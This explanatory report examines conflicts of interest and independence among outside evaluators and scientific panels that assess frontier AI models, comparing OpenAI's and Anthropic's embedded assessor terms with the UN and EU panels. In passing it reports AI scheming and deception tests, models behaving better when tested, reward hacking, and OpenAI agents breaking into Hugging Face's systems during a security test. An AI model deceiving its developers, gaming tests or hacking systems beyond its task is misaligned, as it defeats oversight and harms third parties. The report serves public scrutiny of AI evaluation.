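# Independence and conflicts of interest in panels that evaluate frontier AI models

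## What panels evaluate frontier AI models, and what does independence mean for them?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what can currently be built. Most are large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then refine to follow instructions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the companies that build them. Because the limit keeps moving, lawmakers identify frontier models roughly, by the amount of computation used to train them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵.

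Evaluating a frontier AI model means gathering evidence on whether it is safe to train, use or release. Evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. If it could, the developer may train it to refuse such requests, and evaluators can then try to get around that safeguard. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Evaluators can also examine the company's safety rules and how it decides on a release.

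OpenAI's embedded assessment programme covers most of this range. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November 2026, names four organisations as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data or staff. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will check four claims, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. METR, a nonprofit, will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Goodfire will study the models' internal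 workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses those tests to decide that a model is ready for the public.

Interpreting the results takes a lot of judgment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. An assessor therefore has to decide which scenarios to try, when to stop testing and how alarming an odd result is, and two competent people could disagree on each decision. An assessor's ties are worth asking about because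 they could influence these decisions.

Developers evaluate their own models, and they give several reasons for also using outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites blind spots and the need to validate safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, says a developer may lack data or expertise in highly specialised or classified subjects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything that bears on a model's risks, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders inspect the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

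Without outside evaluators, the public has only the developer's word about a model's safety. This more or less happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that its own external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with strong technical staff, could not properly test the final configuration. Pressure for outside checks grew later in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

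However, few people can do this work. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who previously worked in the nuclear field, said that anyone with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their career. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave only assessors who do not know where to look, or whom no developer would trust with its most sensitive material. Evaluators also need access that only the developer can grant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that the companies "can almost dictate terms" as a result. Both concerns seem largely right, but a ban on ties addresses only the companies' influence over evaluators.

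### Conflicts of interest, independence and bias

In the broad sense, a panel is any group that assesses a developer's models or safety practices and is, or is presented as, outside the developer's management. This includes a team from a single evaluation organisation.

A panel member has a conflict of interest when a second interest could influence their judgment, whether or not it does. The consulting firm Accenture is a fairly clear case. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company, and AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will fund their work directly. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, in which it encourages other firms to use Anthropic's tools. A damning safety report could hurt that business.

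Independence in fact means freedom from influence on one's judgment, while independence in appearance means freedom from ties that would make an informed outsider doubt that the person is free of such influence. An assessor who writes more gently because they privately hope for a job at the developer may still appear independent, but is not independent in fact.

METR says it keeps autonomy over its research methods and takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, except that it can use the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. It wrote that this benefit and its work with nonpublic models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff, and people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. AFP reported that critics, including former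 White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties raise reasonable questions, but they don't show that METR has ever distorted a finding. Outsiders can ask several of those questions only because METR disclosed the ties.

Bias can be apparent or actual. Apparent bias exists when circumstances would lead a reasonable, informed observer to suspect partiality, even without proof that the person was partial. An assessor would appear biased, for example, if she owned shares in the developer whose model she cleared for release. Actual bias is proven partiality in the judgment, as when a message shows that the same assessor agreed to leave out a finding to protect the share price. Actual bias is much harder to establish, since it usually depends on what the person was thinking, which people seldom write down.

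A developer-nominated member is one whom the developer proposed, chose or had to approve. A developer-affiliated member is tied to a developer by employment, money, equity or expected work. A member can be one without the other. Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it, so METR's team is nominated but unaffiliated, unless the free computing power counts as money. If a ministry appointed a Google engineer to an expert panel without consulting Google, she would be affiliated but not nominated. Accenture's evaluators are both nominated and affiliated.

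Selection and payment need different remedies. If a public body chose the panel, no member would owe their seat to a developer, but a Google engineer on it would still be paid by Google. A legal ban on paying evaluators would still let Anthropic pick the unpaid evaluator it expected to be most agreeable. Experts already treat the choice of evaluator as a concern in its own right, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

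There is no agreed limit on how close an evaluator's ties to an AI company can be. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, set a stricter minimum in a public letter of 18 September 2026. They would rule out evaluators that frontier companies own or govern, evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and any reward that depends on the findings. Accenture probably meets Anthropic's criteria, because a firm of its size hardly depends on one client, but it seems unlikely to meet the researchers' criteria.

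### The main bodies compared

Governments and developers have set up several other bodies that claim to judge advanced AI independently. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds. The EU's Scientific Panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has 60 experts on 24-month terms, according to the University of Cambridge. One of them works at the Center for AI Safety, which lists risk assessment, model classification and evaluation methods among the panel's subjects (CAIS, 2026).

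Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The comparison also includes two bodies that are part of the developers' own governance, because the companies present them as a check on management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of OpenAI directors, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who elect Anthropic directors.

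OpenAI chose the four organisations that serve as its embedded assessors and in many cases approves each member of their teams, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

| Body | Who picks the members | Who pays | Developer ties | What a finding triggers |
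|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no payment from AI companies; Goodfire's role looks like contract work to Mowshowitz | Differ by organisation; OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire | Reports to OpenAI and partly to the public; OpenAI chooses its response |
| Embedded assessors at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR uses its own funds | Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools; METR has personal and in-kind ties to AI companies | METR publishes its assessment; Anthropic chooses its response |
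| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | The UN supports the panel's work | Some members have private-sector backgrounds | A report that binds nobody |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The European Commission | The AI Act requires independence from AI providers | Advice, or an alert on which the AI Office may act |
| Microsoft-OpenAI AGI panel | Not stated when the companies announced it | Not stated when the companies announced it | Both companies have money at stake in the answer | On the October 2025 terms, confirmation of AGI would end a revenue-sharing agreement |
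| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | No outside funder | Members are OpenAI directors | The Committee can delay a release over safety concerns |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees elect new ones | Trustees have no equity in Anthropic | Anthropic created the Trust | No findings as such; trustees elect Anthropic directors |

The panel with more power over a developer is also less independent of it. The UN panel is largely independent of any one company but has no power to compel action. The Committee can delay a model's release, but its members sit on the board of the company that wants to release it. OpenAI's nonprofit and business boards also overlap. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, are not also on the board of the business.

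### Two panels that no developer picked

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, runs ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests on which developers often announce high scores. A model can do well on public test questions because they were in its training data, so the foundation certifies only scores from a hidden set. It recruited an academic panel to monitor that process. The first four members were Todd Gureckis, a psychologist at New York University; Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA; Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute; and Vishal Misra, vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia. The panel audits the testing method, oversees the protocol for the hidden questions and helps write guidance on honest benchmarking, while the foundation's staff score the models.

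ARC Prize introduced all four professors by their academic posts and mentioned no jobs at AI developers, though they could still have grants or consulting contracts from them. In the same announcement, the foundation welcomed donations from five AI labs and promised that the money would not affect testing or score verification. The professors therefore audit a process run by an organization that takes money from companies with a stake in the scores. Their presence makes the promise somewhat more credible, but how much depends on whether they could publish a complaint if the foundation objected, and the announcement contains no rule on that.

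The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, picked a panel of seven reviewers to grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. Each reviewer then gave letter grades in six domains, weighing the indicators at their own discretion, and added written reasons. The Institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

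The reviewers were David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, who volunteered, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. None of their published biographies lists a post at a developer. Trager's comes closest to showing a tie, since he regularly advises leaders in government and industry, but it does not specify which companies or whether they pay him. The biographies are short and do not cover shareholdings or consulting income, so they are not enough to establish whether the reviewers had financial ties to developers.

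A company with a failing grade might also object that several reviewers hold strong public views. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Prior opinions differ from financial interests, but they can also influence grades. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the individual grades are confidential.

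The Institute also has a tie to a developer. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Institute, as the lead investor in its first large funding round, announced in 2021. Nothing suggests that he influenced the grades, which seven other people set. Still, an informed outsider would want to know that a co-founder of the Institute had invested in the company that received the highest grade.

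### Reporting, recommending and deciding

A panel that states what it found is reporting, as METR will be when it publishes its assessment of Anthropic's risks. A panel that also says what somebody else should do about the finding is recommending. For example, the Index reviewers advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. A panel whose conclusion by itself changes what a developer may or must do is deciding. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does this when it holds back a release. Bodies that only report or recommend are advisory, meaning that nobody has to act on their findings or recommendations.

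The form of a panel's answer doesn't reliably show which kind of body it is. The AGI panel would decide whether a system is AGI, which sounds like a question of fact, but under the 2025 terms its answer alone would have ended payments between two companies. The EU panel's alert sounds far more forceful, but it doesn't oblige any developer to do anything until the AI Office acts on it.

Ties matter less on an advisory panel than on one that makes decisions only when other experts can see the same evidence. Those experts can then contradict a slanted report, whereas a slanted decision takes effect at once. Reuters reported that six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, while Anthropic's other evaluators have much less. If the six missed something or played it down, hardly anyone outside the company could notice.

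## How can a developer influence the outside experts who evaluate it?

A developer can influence an evaluation without asking anyone to change a conclusion. It might invite an organisation that doesn't study the model's worst risks, keep a troubling model out of scope, or let the evaluator hope to be invited back. It may have a good reason for the same choice, such as protecting trade secrets, so outsiders usually can't tell from the terms of the evaluation alone whether the influence is improper.

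OpenAI's embedded assessments are a useful case because some of the assessors published their terms. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most explicit terms, and Mowshowitz quotes much of what OpenAI and the other three organisations announced.

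| Assessor | Size and length | Access | Money | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models, some unreleased, plus training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Two reports, in which OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire | Researchers who monitor training runs from inside OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Resembles contract work, in Mowshowitz's view | Some findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
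| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only preliminarily | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | No fee, but AI companies supply free use of their models | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Staff on site for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected safety tests | No fee; OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace | One report, on released models only, in which OpenAI may request redactions |

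### Choosing the organisation and its people

A developer that chooses which organisation evaluates its model also largely chooses what gets tested. Apollo specialises in deceptive behaviour, so readers would learn little from even a harsh and thorough Apollo report about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer could also favour organisations with a record of mild reports and avoid blunter ones. Either choice could give the public a more favourable picture of the model, even if every assessor reported honestly.

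OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research built for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sabotage and strategic deception. After the earlier project, Apollo's staff will need less time to learn how OpenAI works, and this gives OpenAI an ordinary reason to pick organisations it knows. But the 2025 publication also presented an early method for reducing scheming. If Apollo helped develop that method and OpenAI uses some version of it on current models, Apollo would partly be judging its own work.

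OpenAI can approve individual assessors, which lets it screen Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems before the pilot starts. Some screening seems unavoidable because the assessors will be around unreleased models. AI companies also worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

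Still, a developer could use the same power to turn away the researcher most likely to find a problem. The assessed company is also an odd choice to police conflicts of interest, because OpenAI has a strong reason to catch an assessor's ties to Google but much less reason to catch an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI declines, but not which staff OpenAI rejects.

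### Limiting what evaluators can see

An accurate report can mislead if the evaluator saw only part of the evidence. Transluce will review "select" internal tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games the way its work is scored). If OpenAI happened to select its best tests, Transluce could rightly praise them, and readers might take this as praise for OpenAI's testing as a whole. To reduce this risk, Transluce can request more access as it goes. OpenAI decides each request, but Transluce will say publicly how any refusals affected its conclusions.

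METR has more freedom within a narrower area. It will set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but at first only for OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

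OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These are reasonable grounds, since a company can't take back a secret once a rival has it. But almost anything interesting inside a frontier developer is intellectual property, so the IP exception could cover nearly everything Apollo would want to see.

Some precautions protect secrets without hiding anything from the evaluator. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA, both had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could still read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, though an escort might discourage frank conversation.

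Evaluators can also run out of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated how the agents had behaved. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that the three at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' outputs often missed key details or were overconfident.

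METR's *Featured Research* lists that inquiry among the risk assessments for which METR accepts no compensation, so payment was not the problem. But an unpaid investigator with only six days can miss as much as a paid one. Six days was little time to judge an attack by hundreds of agents, though a company in the middle of a security incident may well struggle to host visitors for long.

### Deciding which employees may talk

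Employees often know where the problems are. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Only two of the four assessors seemed to her to have permission to talk to OpenAI's employees.

Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio reported that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning would therefore have to let the company know that she wanted to talk, and many people in her position would probably keep quiet.

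A second rule bars Apollo from using what employees tell it in its publications unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. There is a decent argument for this rule, since employees can be wrong, especially about other teams' work, and others can later hold OpenAI to a formal statement. The rule works badly when the employee is right and OpenAI would rather not confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal, but the public still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

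OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. These options loosen the restrictions somewhat, but neither gives an employee a private way to raise a concern with an assessor. METR had proposed private staff interviews in October, a month before OpenAI announced the pilot.

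These employees' position became more delicate when OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluations. Korbak called Altman's wording "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The account that Boise State Public Radio carried doesn't include OpenAI's reasons for the firings or show that the three were fired for helping or defending outside evaluators. Even so, a colleague deciding whether to speak frankly to Apollo would probably think about Korbak's firing.

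The critics are right that OpenAI's pilot falls short of Altman's commitment. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Von Arx noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, answered that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Ahmad's answer doesn't contradict the criticism, because access can be deep in a few places and still fall well short of an employee's. Mowshowitz took roughly this view. He welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but said it did not meet Altman's commitment.

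### Payment, donors and shares

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset the developer. The developer can fairly argue that evaluations cost money and that the company creating the risk should pay for them. Transluce avoided the problem by taking no fee for itself or its staff. OpenAI pays only for things Transluce could hardly get elsewhere, such as the computing power to run unreleased models.

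METR is funded by donations. It uses its free access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the access supports more of its work than evaluations alone. Governments sometimes pay evaluators too. Apollo Research said that the UK's AI Security Institute had contracted it to develop tests for deception.

Evaluators can take donations instead of the developer's money, but donors can have interests of their own. The critic Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations, and that donors' stakes in AI companies can go undisclosed. The forum is a group of evaluation organisations that publishes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. A donor with a large stake in a developer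 could lose money if a grantee's report frightened customers away, and the grantee might worry about this even if the donor never interfered. This tie is less direct than a fee from the developer, and it probably matters less for an organisation with many donors.

An evaluator can be partly owned by a rival of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, during Goodfire's first large funding round, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from damaging findings about OpenAI and from learning how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI may worry more about the second. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

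OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire creates a competing incentive, since Goodfire has a reason to please OpenAI if it might one day sell itself to OpenAI. The two ties don't necessarily cancel out, because they could affect different people at Goodfire, or the same person at different times. Anthropic also had a plausible reason to invest that was unrelated to OpenAI, since every developer needs tools like Goodfire's and few companies make them.

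### Reviewing reports before publication

Developers used to have a simpler form of control, because they often reported outside findings to the public themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it included outside testers' findings in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. Apollo and Transluce will now write their own reports, which is an improvement.

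OpenAI will see Transluce's report before the public does. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Evaluators have good reason to show developers their findings before publishing them. If an evaluator finds a way past a safeguard, publishing it immediately would tell attackers about it before the developer could fix it. The principles that OpenAI issued in September 2026 therefore gave developers time to fix problems before they were published, as *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported. But the delay also means that by the time the public reads about a flaw, the developer can say it has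 fixed it, and the evaluator may not have checked. After METR and Redwood's summer exercise, for example, OpenAI told them that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and they said that they had not verified the fixes.

That exercise also had stricter publication terms than the November pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether it is short because there was little to report.

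The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems the hardest restriction in Transluce's agreement to defend. If Transluce caught such a model deceiving its developers, it could not publish that result. Publication could hurt OpenAI, since rivals would like to know what its unreleased models can do. But a developer's own staff and systems may rely on these models for months before the public hears of them, and assessors went inside partly to find out how such models behave.

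Transluce could alert OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce calls the Committee independent, although its members are OpenAI directors. Transluce first takes a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Committee. If that doesn't settle the matter, the final step is to approach the Committee directly. These steps should help if a cautious lawyer has redacted too much, but they help less if OpenAI's leadership and directors agree that a finding should stay private, because nobody outside OpenAI has a say.

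### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic made its pledge in September 2026, before OpenAI did, and six METR employees had started work inside Anthropic by mid-October. They have Anthropic laptops and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. This is very different from Apollo's list of approved employees.

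Publication terms are looser as well. Reuters reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had become more open as they went on.

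However, METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It therefore has less freedom to publish than Transluce has at OpenAI. Anthropic treats METR better than OpenAI does, but this is not true for every evaluator.

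Even METR's team is small for the job. Anthropic compared its programme to placing permanent inspectors in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind the process. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. If he is right, Anthropic's staff will influence METR a lot just by pointing it to what they think is important, even if they do so in good faith.

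### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR was already working on a separate assessment of Anthropic when the embedded programme began. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research, since a large speed-up could produce dangerous capabilities with little warning. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, and the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

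METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of capability tests had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

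This is probably the best example so far of what outside experts can learn when a developer cooperates. The index scores included unreleased models, and only people with access to the private risk report could have compared the two versions. A group with no relationship to Anthropic would have had to guess at this information.

The public can't check most of the work, though. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR wrote, in a passage that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added a table showing which key evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its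 judgment far more than was ideal. As Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a good one if METR's conclusions are correct, because rivals who learned how to speed up their research would add to the risk METR describes. However, readers have to trust that the redactions went no further than this reason requires.

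### Job offers

The evaluators' own ties matter more when so much of the evidence is hidden. METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites, show that one person on its assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman complained that METR still answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist question about whether any evaluator works for the developer at the same time. The answer was literally correct, since a candidate is not an employee. The disclosure let readers take the talks into account, but to know how much to discount the findings, they would also need to know which parts of the assessment the person worked on and whether the person stepped back once the talks began.

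A job offer can influence an evaluator more than a fee does. METR gains nothing if one of its staff moves to Anthropic, but that person might gain a much larger salary and shares in a company about to go public. Someone in that position could soften a sentence without noticing. The direction of any pressure in this assessment is less clear. Anthropic might have preferred a lower estimate to protect its safety reputation, but it was also weeks from selling shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed. The criticism of the public risk report is somewhat better evidence that METR's team was not trying to please Anthropic.

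People also move from developers to evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which covered OpenAI and other companies. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman objects that asking about simultaneous employment would reveal neither case. Both men probably knew things about OpenAI that made them better evaluators. But a former employee may go easy on old friends, or be harder on a company he left unhappily, and a reader who doesn't know about the old job can't consider either possibility.

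Developers recruit from evaluation organisations because few other people have the skills. A cooling-off period would slow this hiring. The terms Transluce listed for its pilot don't include one, although Transluce also points readers to a separate policy on its independence. On the listed terms alone, an assessor could finish the six weeks in January and start work at OpenAI in February.

### Renewing access

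Most of these arrangements are initial trials, and the developer decides whether to continue them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Starting small is sensible for OpenAI because it can find out whether an outside team keeps secrets before sharing more of them. But Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give it next time.

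METR has long been open about its dependence on AI companies. Its post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* named companies' willingness to grant access as one factor in how much evaluation METR could do. The post added that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. An evaluator that loses a company's goodwill could lose more than one assignment. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had received some of the non-public evidence behind the report through other collaborations, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

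That same review is the best evidence that the fear of losing access doesn't always stop evaluators from criticising a developer. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The report relied on a survey of how people at Anthropic used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR closer access than any other evaluator. OpenAI likewise signed a new agreement with METR after the summer exercise exposed weaknesses in its monitoring.

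METR can be blunt more easily than most of these organisations because it is the best known, and a developer that dropped it would have to explain why. Smaller evaluators have less protection. Anthropic, for example, has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio is assessing Anthropic's work on biological weapons while Anthropic has yet to decide whether to grant them.

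## How do public scientific panels treat members who work for AI developers?

When governments appoint a panel, developers cannot pick its members or decide whether to invite them back. But governments still have to decide whether developers' employees may join, and their rules differ. Employees of AI companies may sit on the UN's scientific panel if they disclose their interests, but the EU bars them from its panel. For the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks that 30 countries commissioned, company staff mainly comment on drafts.

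| | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) | Article 68 of the AI Act (2024) and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 | Commission by countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit; principles and procedures (2024) |
| Who picks the experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The European Commission picks up to 60, within national quotas | Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel; a chair leads the writers |
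| Rule on developer ties | Members must disclose conflicts of interest | Members must be independent of AI providers | Company staff act as reviewers |
| What the public learns about members | Short biographies | Declarations of interests, under the AI Act | Names and affiliations |
| What a report can set in motion | Discussion among governments | An investigation by the AI Office, after an alert | Discussion among governments |

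### How the UN chose its panel

The UN panel's legal basis is *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in August. It provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms and summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel presents its report at an annual UN meeting on AI governance. UN officials don't review or approve the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the panel cannot set or enforce rules.

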